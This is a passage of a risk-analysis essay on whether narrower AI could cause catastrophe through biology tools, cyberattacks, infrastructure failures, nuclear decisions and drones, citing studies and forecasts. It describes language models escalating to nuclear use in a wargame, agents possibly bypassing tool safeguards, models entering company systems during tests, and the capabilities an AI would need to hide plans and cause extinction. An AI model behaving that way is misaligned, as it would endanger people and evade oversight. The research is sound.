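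RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 AI biological tools "red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "amber", meaning that each needs a follow-up assessment. Several of the red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pathogen evade immunity. Eight of the 13 were fully open source. The published index doesn't name the tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a precaution against misuse.

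The 13 red tools are 23% of the finalists, but the researchers selected the finalists for their advanced capabilities, so this percentage can't be applied to biology tools in general. More than 13 of the 1,131 tools could be dangerous, because most of the others never received a score. A red rating is a reason to act, not an estimate of the probability of harm. An immune-evasion predictor can receive one even though vaccine developers use it to prepare for new variants and an attacker would still have to make the virus.

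### The 3% figure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that only 3% of 375 biological AI models have safeguards. Its source, an Epoch AI post by Villalobos and Atanasov titled *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), gives slightly different numbers. It found safeguards in fewer than 3% of "over 360" models, or about ten. Villalobos and Atanasov counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards. This definition was generous, because an evaluation can inform a decision about release but doesn't itself stop anyone from misusing a model.

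Epoch AI updated the figure in 2026 with the newer catalogue of 1,196 models and found documented safeguards on 3.2% of them, this time counting risk evaluations separately. The overall percentage was stable, but 95% of leading general LLMs had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models (about 17). The general systems that people worry about most for other reasons are much better protected against biological misuse than the specialised ones.

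Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data. Its staff checked every safeguard the language models identified, which would catch false positives but not safeguards that the language models missed or that developers never documented. More importantly, many biology models may not need safeguards. A low percentage with safeguards would be alarming for tools that predict how to make viruses more transmissible, but not for tools that improve industrial enzymes. Existing safeguards may also be weak, since filtering training data offers only limited protection once anyone can download and modify a model.

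Both surveys mostly show which models exist and how freely people can get them. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* reasonably objects that a catalogue can record a model's size and safeguards without establishing what the model enables people to do. Little published work measures the dangerous capabilities of specialised models directly, partly because making a harmful design to test whether it works would be dangerous and possibly illegal.

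### Can AI help novices in the laboratory?

Researchers have better evidence about chatbots than about specialised biology models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no immediate risk from either LLMs or biological tools. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had added precautions to new models because they could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of experts on a written test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, but this left open whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

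Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial on this question. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all internet access. A randomly chosen half could also use the best LLMs of mid-2025, with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease.

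Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). With nine successes in total, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. At least for beginners, the results suggest that those models help modestly and are unlikely to have a huge effect.

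Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. This fits the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing. But the quality of the models' advice was also part of the barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave participants wrong advice, including about which materials to use. Models from 2026 gave better answers.

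*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The paper is right that inexperience is a poor safeguard, since people can gain experience. Yet over 90% of the participants in the trial failed even though the researchers supplied a working laboratory, all the materials and a harmless virus. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, and handle a dangerous pathogen without becoming ill or attracting attention. But they could also take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

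Automation could make practical skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments, so the person requesting an experiment no longer needs the skill to carry it out. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals. As Turner notes, the demonstrations don't establish that novices could do dangerous work there.

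### What experts expect

The most widely quoted forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. If the yearly risk held steady for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher rate.

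Most of the experts expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Even so, a later survey doesn't suggest that experts now put the risk at 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about the novice trial before its results were known. The median forecast for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. These respondents expected 27% of the novices with LLMs to succeed. After they learned that only 5.2% had, their median forecast for an outbreak fell to 0.2%.

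In the second survey, a quarter of respondents initially gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold range. Their median forecast was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with LLMs. By these forecasts, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, which is plausible because an attacker also has to complete the other stages.

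The first survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from evading their safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI. But the lower estimate also assumes that the most capable models remain closed, and people can already download capable open models and run them where no developer can monitor them.

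The forecasts used a threshold of 100,000 deaths, about 8,000 times lower than the threshold for a global catastrophe, and covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The 1.5% is therefore not a yearly chance of civilisation-threatening disaster. A separate model in GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* suggests that the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker could rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helps with attack planning and enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza. The extra risk comes to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far below the 800 million threshold for a global catastrophe. These forecasts also concern help from LLMs, so they provide little evidence about the worse pathogens that specialised tools might make possible.

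### General agents with specialised tools

A person no longer has to understand a design tool to use it, because an AI agent can choose the tool, prepare its inputs, interpret the results and try again. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested how much combining agents with design tools adds. It gave 15 leading LLMs 30 harmful design tasks in which each model had to propose small changes to a protein. To avoid making anything dangerous, it scored the proposals mainly against experiments other scientists had already published.

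On their scale, a proposal scores 0 if it was as dangerous as the average change measured in the same experiment, and 1 if it was one standard deviation more dangerous. The pooled score was 0.359 when the models answered once without tools and 0.475 when they used biological tools over several rounds. The share of proposals in the most dangerous tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with about 10% for random choices.

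The gain of 0.116 is about a third of the original score but only about a ninth of a standard deviation. Some of it may have come from the extra rounds rather than the tools, because the comparison meant to separate the two effects was too noisy. A single change that looks harmful in one experiment is also very far from a working pathogen. The LLMs' strong performance without tools is more striking. General models are beginning to do some of the work of specialised ones, though they remain short of AGI.

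*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents could both make biological tools usable by non-experts and help experts coordinate more ambitious designs. The division between chatbots that increase the number of attackers and design tools that increase the severity of attacks is therefore weakening. In the invented example above, one system could raise both numbers, and the effects would multiply.

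The combination also gives defenders an opportunity, because someone who needs an agent to operate a design tool must get past the agent's safeguards. Nearly all leading LLMs have safeguards, while almost no specialised models do. This doesn't stop an expert who can run the tool directly or a novice with an unprotected open model. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that protections built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may bypass them. It recommends access controls, logs and human review for the riskiest work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise calls for safeguards on the whole system of agent, software and laboratory equipment, and adds that logs are only useful if someone examines them.

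Stopping AGI would do little about any of this, because the agents and tools in these studies already exist.

### Screening and defence

A digital design can't hurt anyone until it is made into physical material, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. These companies can check whether an order resembles a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening happens at the same point whether the design came from a human expert, a protein model or an AGI, so its value depends unusually little on which kind of AI is most dangerous.

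AI can make DNA orders harder to screen. Microsoft researchers found that AI-altered versions of harmful proteins could pass the software that DNA companies used, as Zakaria notes, and their discovery led to better detection methods. Upgraded software now catches some altered sequences, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but it will need further updates as design tools improve. Gaps in the law are a larger problem. American screening policy doesn't bind the whole private market, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Manlangit and colleagues found no enforceable rule in the United States or Britain that applies to AI-generated protein designs before someone tries to make them. The forecast that safeguards would remove most of the added risk assumed mandatory screening, so it offers no reassurance about present policy.

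Defenders can use the same models to detect pathogens and to develop vaccines and antiviral drugs. Faster design may help both defenders and attackers less than it seems, because physical work takes most of the time. Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of that year. Cutting the design time to an hour would hardly have changed the date of the first vaccinations. To deliver vaccines much sooner, AI would have to shorten testing and production as well.

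Some defences work without advance knowledge of the pathogen. Cleaner indoor air can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, natural or engineered, and broad-spectrum antivirals could work against whole families of viruses. A RAND team included public health preparedness among nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, because an attack that is less likely to succeed is less tempting. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the team's lead author as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If so, governments still have time to build these defences, though installing air filtration in a country's schools and hospitals takes years, while a new design tool can spread worldwide in a day.

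## Could AI in cyberattacks, infrastructure and weapons cause a catastrophe without AGI?

Cyberattacks, infrastructure failures and nuclear wars work through things that people have already built: flawed software, the grids and markets that run on it, and about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Starting a pandemic, by contrast, requires someone to make and release a pathogen. All three could in principle kill on a vast scale without AGI. Researchers know most about cyberattacks, which are hard to turn into mass death, and least about nuclear decisions, where AI would only have to contribute to one bad choice because the weapons already exist.

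### The race between attack and repair

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider run commands on the machine. Attackers who find such a flaw have to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders have to write a fix, publish it and get it onto every affected machine. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing both exploits and fixes. It does much less to speed up installation, which depends on millions of separate owners.

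Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a fix each month (these figures are invented). If attackers need a month to turn the published fix into an exploit, half of the machines are still vulnerable by then. If they need only a day, about 98% are, which gives them nearly twice as many targets even though people install fixes just as quickly.

For Epoch AI, Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Finding a new flaw can cost even less. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell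 exploit in ten hours*, the security firm Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model to examine the code of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. For about $25, the model found a flaw and a way to use it to take full control of the server.

Defenders have a lasting advantage because they can search their own code first, and a flaw they fix usually stays fixed. If AI finds most of the serious flaws in old software, attackers will eventually have fewer to use, though that could take years. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the current exponential rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

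Cheap discovery of software flaws may also matter less to criminals than it seems. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that most criminals rely on flaws that are years old, because so many machines never receive the fixes. As of September, he had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws. But he expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can run a whole attack for them, so his argument about their current needs is little reassurance about what they could do.

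### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in it during an audit that OpenAI paid for. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Wiz team independently found the same flaw and a second one some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The flaws let an attacker run code without a password on almost any server that used PHP.

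Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that human researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. The firm Calif later used AI to write a working exploit, and thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. But it used only generally available models and no special tools, so a skilled attacker could have done the same.

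PHP's maintainers prepared the fixes in secret with OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says this work took two months. The group planned to protect the largest web hosts before attackers learned of the flaws, and almost succeeded. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model of cooperation that broke down "at the moment of truth". Details leaked shortly before the release, and the cyber agencies of the European Union and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline. OffSeq's decoy servers received the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, according to its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

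Amazon had recorded an attempted attack even earlier, on 17 October, four days before PHP released its emergency fixes, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Either someone had stolen the details of the flaws or someone else had found them independently. When the fixes arrived, many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and how to get the update.

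The feared wave of break-ins did not follow at once. As of 26 October there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One laboratory had logged more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher had seen 35 attacks succeed, but only on decoy servers he had made easy to break into. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), from the monitoring company GreyNoise, counted 209,276 attempts and two successes by 28 October, both by one attacker against GreyNoise's own vulnerable sensors.

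Whittaker credits the outcome to the head start given to large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and he calls it lucky. The outcome may also have got worse. On 4 November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers". Later that month, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) covered another flaw that reopened the same attack path. In December, security people were still arguing about whether they had overreacted, a question *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses.

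Two teams with similar models found the same flaw within weeks of each other, a detail that got less attention but that I would put more weight on. If that is typical, defenders who fix what their models find will also remove much of what attackers' models would have found, but nobody will be able to count on keeping a flaw secret for long. One case can't show how typical it is, and in this one the people who reported the flaws wanted to fix them. If a hostile team had found them first, the attackers would have had the two months to prepare.

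### Filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro

Nobody can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated this lag for Epoch AI by taking GLM 5.3, then the best open-weight model on a combined index of hacking tests, and checking when closed models had reached the same score. The lag looks shorter for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best closed models in December.

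Moonshot tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from adding to the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

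The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who wanted a more capable model could use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. One company's restraint does little to reduce the total risk while a rival gives away a model that is better at the same tasks.

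Even the filtered model is strong. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on three simulated computer networks, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as the closed Anthropic model, which dates from June 2026. Neither model finished the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in November, so its model trailed the closed one by about five months.

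Filtering probably worked so poorly because hacking is a narrow task that general-purpose models perform. Kimi's launch post describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" and advertises coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Much of what a model learns about repairing software also applies to breaking it. Limits on the largest general models would therefore slow the growth of hacking ability, but they would not do the same for specialised biology tools, and they would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

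None of this requires AGI. In the PHP case, people chose the target, checked the results and decided how to use them. However, models have also entered real companies' systems during tests that went wrong.

### From broken computers to deaths

To kill large numbers of people, cyberattackers would have to stop power, water, food distribution or medical care over a wide area and prevent repairs for weeks. The NotPetya malware of 2017 crippled ports, factories and hospitals and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, but caused few if any known deaths.

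In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Even if each customer account served three people, hackers would need around 1,200 simultaneous attacks of that size to cut off 800 million people, the number who would have to die for an event to count as a global catastrophe. AI agents could do much of the preparation, which makes simultaneous attacks more feasible than they were in 2015, but the agents would still face different equipment and defences at each site.

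Even a very large blackout may kill few people. In July 2012, the largest blackout in history cut power to more than 600 million people in India, but most had it back within about a day and very few died. It still comes close to a catastrophe by Grey and Segerie's looser definition. Physical damage is more dangerous because the biggest grid transformers can take more than a year to replace. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Millions of people could die if a continent lost power for months. To kill a tenth of humanity, a cyberattack would probably have to cause outages like that on several continents or trigger a war.

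### When many operators make the same mistake

Infrastructure can also fail without an attacker. Operators use AI to forecast demand, schedule maintenance and set prices. Many of them may buy it from the same few suppliers, in which case their errors would tend to coincide instead of cancelling out.

If 100 electricity companies each forecast tomorrow's demand with a typical error of 60 megawatts, and the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the typical total error will be 60 × √100 = 600 megawatts. If all the companies use the same model and its forecast is wrong in a heatwave, the errors go in the same direction and add up to 60 × 100 = 6,000 megawatts. That is twice the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts that Europe's main grid keeps reserves to cover. A regulator who inspected the companies one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each forecast is as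 accurate as it was when the errors were independent.

Automated systems can also react to each other. The best-documented case is the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

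Share prices fell with the futures. Then the futures exchange's safeguard halted trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and futures prices began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because firms that normally traded them had pulled back, and some shares in well-known companies sold for a cent each. By about 3 p.m., some 15 minutes after the halt, most shares were back near their earlier prices.

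These programs were simple by today's standards, and no part of the loop needed intelligence, so correlated failure is a danger even with narrow AI. More capable AI might avoid some of the cruder mistakes, for example by detecting that its own sales were driving down the price. But several capable systems trained on similar data might also reach the same wrong conclusion at the same moment and act on it before anyone could object.

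The five-second halt worked because trading can be paused. A power grid can't be paused in the same way because supply and demand have to match continuously, and the automatic disconnections that protect one part of the grid can overload the next. Hospitals and water companies can't stop for long either, so they need spare capacity, manual controls and suppliers who don't all fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals that relied on its software on the same morning. They recovered over the following days because staff could still repair the machines by hand. As long as people can make such repairs, a global catastrophe from correlated errors alone seems unlikely.

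### Minutes to decide

With nuclear weapons, it is clear how so many people could die. A large nuclear war could kill far more than 10% of humanity, mostly through famine, although whether it could cause extinction is a separate question. AI could make such a war more likely by misleading or rushing the people who control the weapons, even if it had no control over them itself.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. After satellites detect the launch and officers assess it, a president might have under ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles land. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Sunlight reflected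 from clouds had triggered the alarm.

People who favour AI in early warning can fairly cite this case. A system that combined satellite images, radar and intelligence might have recognised the reflection immediately. Analysing the data in seconds would also give leaders more time to think, call the other side or wait for a second source. Bad information has caused most of the known nuclear close calls, so better information ought to prevent some.

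The benefit depends on how people respond to the better system. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day, that the system would detect it, and that false alarms occur on one day in 1,000. Then about 1% of alarms are real. If AI reduces false alarms to one day in 10,000, about 9% are real, so each alarm deserves more trust, but most are still false.

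The risk of a mistaken launch is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one. In the example, the rate falls tenfold, from about one every three years to one every 27. If leaders stay as sceptical as before, the risk falls tenfold too. But few officers would ever have seen the improved system make a mistake, and if this made leaders more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, the risk would rise. There have also been no nuclear missile attacks to train such a system on, so its accuracy in a real one would depend on simulations.

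Rivals could also use up the extra minutes. If one side can plan and strike faster with AI, the other has a reason to decide faster, and both may end up with less time to decide than before.

Conventional war provides some evidence of this pressure. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system marked as a target in Gaza, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed this and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the officers were right, a person formally approved every strike but had almost no time to judge it.

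### Finding the other side's weapons

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, because nobody gains from striking first if the victim can strike back. States protect their retaliatory forces mainly by hiding them in submarines or on mobile launchers. AI could help find them by searching satellite images for the launchers or by picking out a submarine's faint signal from the noise of the sea.

An attacker would need near-perfect results. If a country has four submarines at sea and its enemy has an independent 90% chance of locating each one, the enemy finds all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the remaining third of cases, at least one survives, and a single American Ohio-class submarine carries around 90 warheads. The ocean also limits detection in ways that better analysis can't overcome, because AI can't recover a signal that no sensor recorded.

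So AI is unlikely to make a first strike against a major nuclear power safe any time soon, but fear of a first strike could do damage much earlier. A country with a few dozen missiles on trucks might respond to reports of AI tracking, even if the tracking doesn't work, by planning to launch as soon as it received warning of an attack, or by letting local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. Either step would protect its nuclear force but make an accidental war more likely.

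### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave as national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers, over a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

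At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, even when it was losing badly, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and won none of them. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply as the deadline approached and won 75%. This finding is more useful than the 95% figure because a model that looked cautious in one test became aggressive when the researcher changed the timing. A defence ministry that tested a model only in slow-moving crises could misjudge how it would act in a fast one.

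These numbers can't be used to estimate the chance of a real nuclear war. The models played for points in a game where nuclear use was an ordinary option and nobody could die, and they may well have recognised it as fiction. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people in war games also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders have since 1945. The sample was small (three models and 21 games), and all three models are now out of date. Most importantly, no government is known to let a language model make such decisions. A more realistic experiment would measure whether advice from a model changes human officers' choices.

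The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. These commitments cover the final order but not the software that identifies possible missiles on radar, summarises intelligence or ranks the president's options. In a crisis lasting ten minutes, the person in control may have little other information.

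## Which dangers from narrower AI could end in extinction or permanent collapse?

A disaster that killed 800 million people would leave more than seven billion alive. Even a nuclear war that AI had helped to start would probably leave billions alive. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, which would leave about three billion survivors. Some other climate modellers expect less smoke and a milder famine. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill nearly all of those three billion as well.

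### Why some people would probably survive

People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and a few groups in the Amazon and the Indian Ocean avoid almost all contact with outsiders. A failure of power or trade that starved a city wouldn't affect people who catch or grow all their own food. A warhead destroys only one area. A virus that has killed most of its hosts has fewer people left to infect, and the survivors have good reason to avoid one another.

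Societies have recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered in about two hundred years. Disease, war and forced labour killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas in the century or so after 1492, yet tens of millions of their descendants are alive today. If a million people survived a global disaster and the population grew by 1% a year, it would reach eight billion after about 900 years.

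Industry might be harder to rebuild than the population. Survivors would have books and plenty of scrap metal, but earlier generations have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. In past collapses, neighbouring societies kept useful skills alive, but a worldwide collapse would leave none to do so. A permanent collapse is therefore easier to cause than extinction, though nobody knows by how much.

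### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, a RAND team tried to work out how AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

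They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's warheads at the areas with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Pathogens were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves.

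Isolation can greatly increase the number of survivors. Suppose, with invented figures, that seven pathogens each independently kill 90% of the people they reach. If all seven reached everyone, one person in ten million would survive, or about 800 people worldwide. But if one person in 10,000 lived somewhere that none of the pathogens reached, about 800,000 people would survive, however many pathogens there were. To cause extinction, an attacker would have to find those people and kill them in some other way.

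Ordinary carbon emissions also fell short of causing extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The world emits only about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of these gases, so 300 million tonnes would be more than 30,000 years' worth of emissions at that rate. Someone would have to build a huge new chemical industry without any government stopping it.

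The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of causing it, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep operating without people once society began to collapse. The team also thought none of its scenarios could happen by accident, although someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four.

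RAND's attacker was the AI itself. People who attacked with the help of narrower AI would have to supply whatever it lacked:

| Requirement | What narrower AI could add | What people would still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of killing everyone | Nothing | The aim, which very few groups have ever had |
| Control of physical systems | Designs, and break-ins to some plants and networks | Laboratories, factories, weapons and staff |
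| Helpers and secrecy | Persuasive messages, forged video, false records | A conspiracy that lasts for years and deceives many of its own members |
| Carrying on after society collapses | Machines that run for a while without orders | Power, repairs and a hunt for the last survivors |

The last requirement is the hardest to meet without AGI. To keep power stations, factories and robots running without people, a system would have to do nearly all the work people do now. Human attackers could do some of that work, but they would depend on the same collapsing society as their victims.

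They could avoid the problem only with a method that needs no follow-up. The long-lived gases are one example. Another might be mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in 2024 that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. If narrower AI can cause extinction at all, the most likely way is probably by helping someone make something that spreads or persists by itself.

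The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects to RAND's reassurance about AGI, arguing that an AI that had already taken control could easily cause extinction. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have billions of years to kill everyone. This is a good objection, but it hardly applies to narrower AI, which would have to do its damage while governments were still fighting back. A human dictator might also have plenty of time, but would have little reason to kill all of their subjects.

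### Ten billion drones

Autonomous weapons might seem to be an exception, because a machine needs little intelligence to hunt people. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification included drone swarms among the dangers of narrow AI. Turchin examined them in more detail in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, using sources up to early 2018. He points out that once a robot army exists, the program for killing everyone could be a few lines long: find a human, kill the human, repeat.

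Turchin began with a deliberately crude calculation, rounding the world's population up to ten billion and assuming that each drone would kill one person. At $30 each, the price of a small camera drone, the swarm would cost $300 billion, excluding delivery. Delivery would be a serious problem, because such drones could fly for only about ten minutes and cover a kilometre or two. If each weighed 100 grams, the swarm would weigh a million tonnes.

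He thought a superpower might pay up to $100 billion, or $10 per drone. He estimated that making a thousand times as many drones could cut the price of each to about $1.30. Small combustion engines might extend the drones' range to 1,000 kilometres, though people on the most remote islands could still escape.

Turchin sets other conditions besides cost and range. The drones would have to get through defences. Someone would have to build an enormous stock of them, which would then have to be used against civilians, perhaps because of a world war, a hacker or a mistaken command. Superintelligence would also have to arrive at least several years after cheap, miniature drone brains, so extinction by drones is mainly a danger if AGI arrives late. He put the chance at about 1%, but he gives no time period or calculation, so this is best read as a guess.

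Drone warfare has since grown enormously, but drones are not close to these prices. Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024, and a basic attack drone cost around $400. Ten billion of them would cost $4 trillion and take 5,000 years to make at Ukraine's 2024 rate. Many drones also miss or lose their signal, so killing everyone would take far more than one per person.

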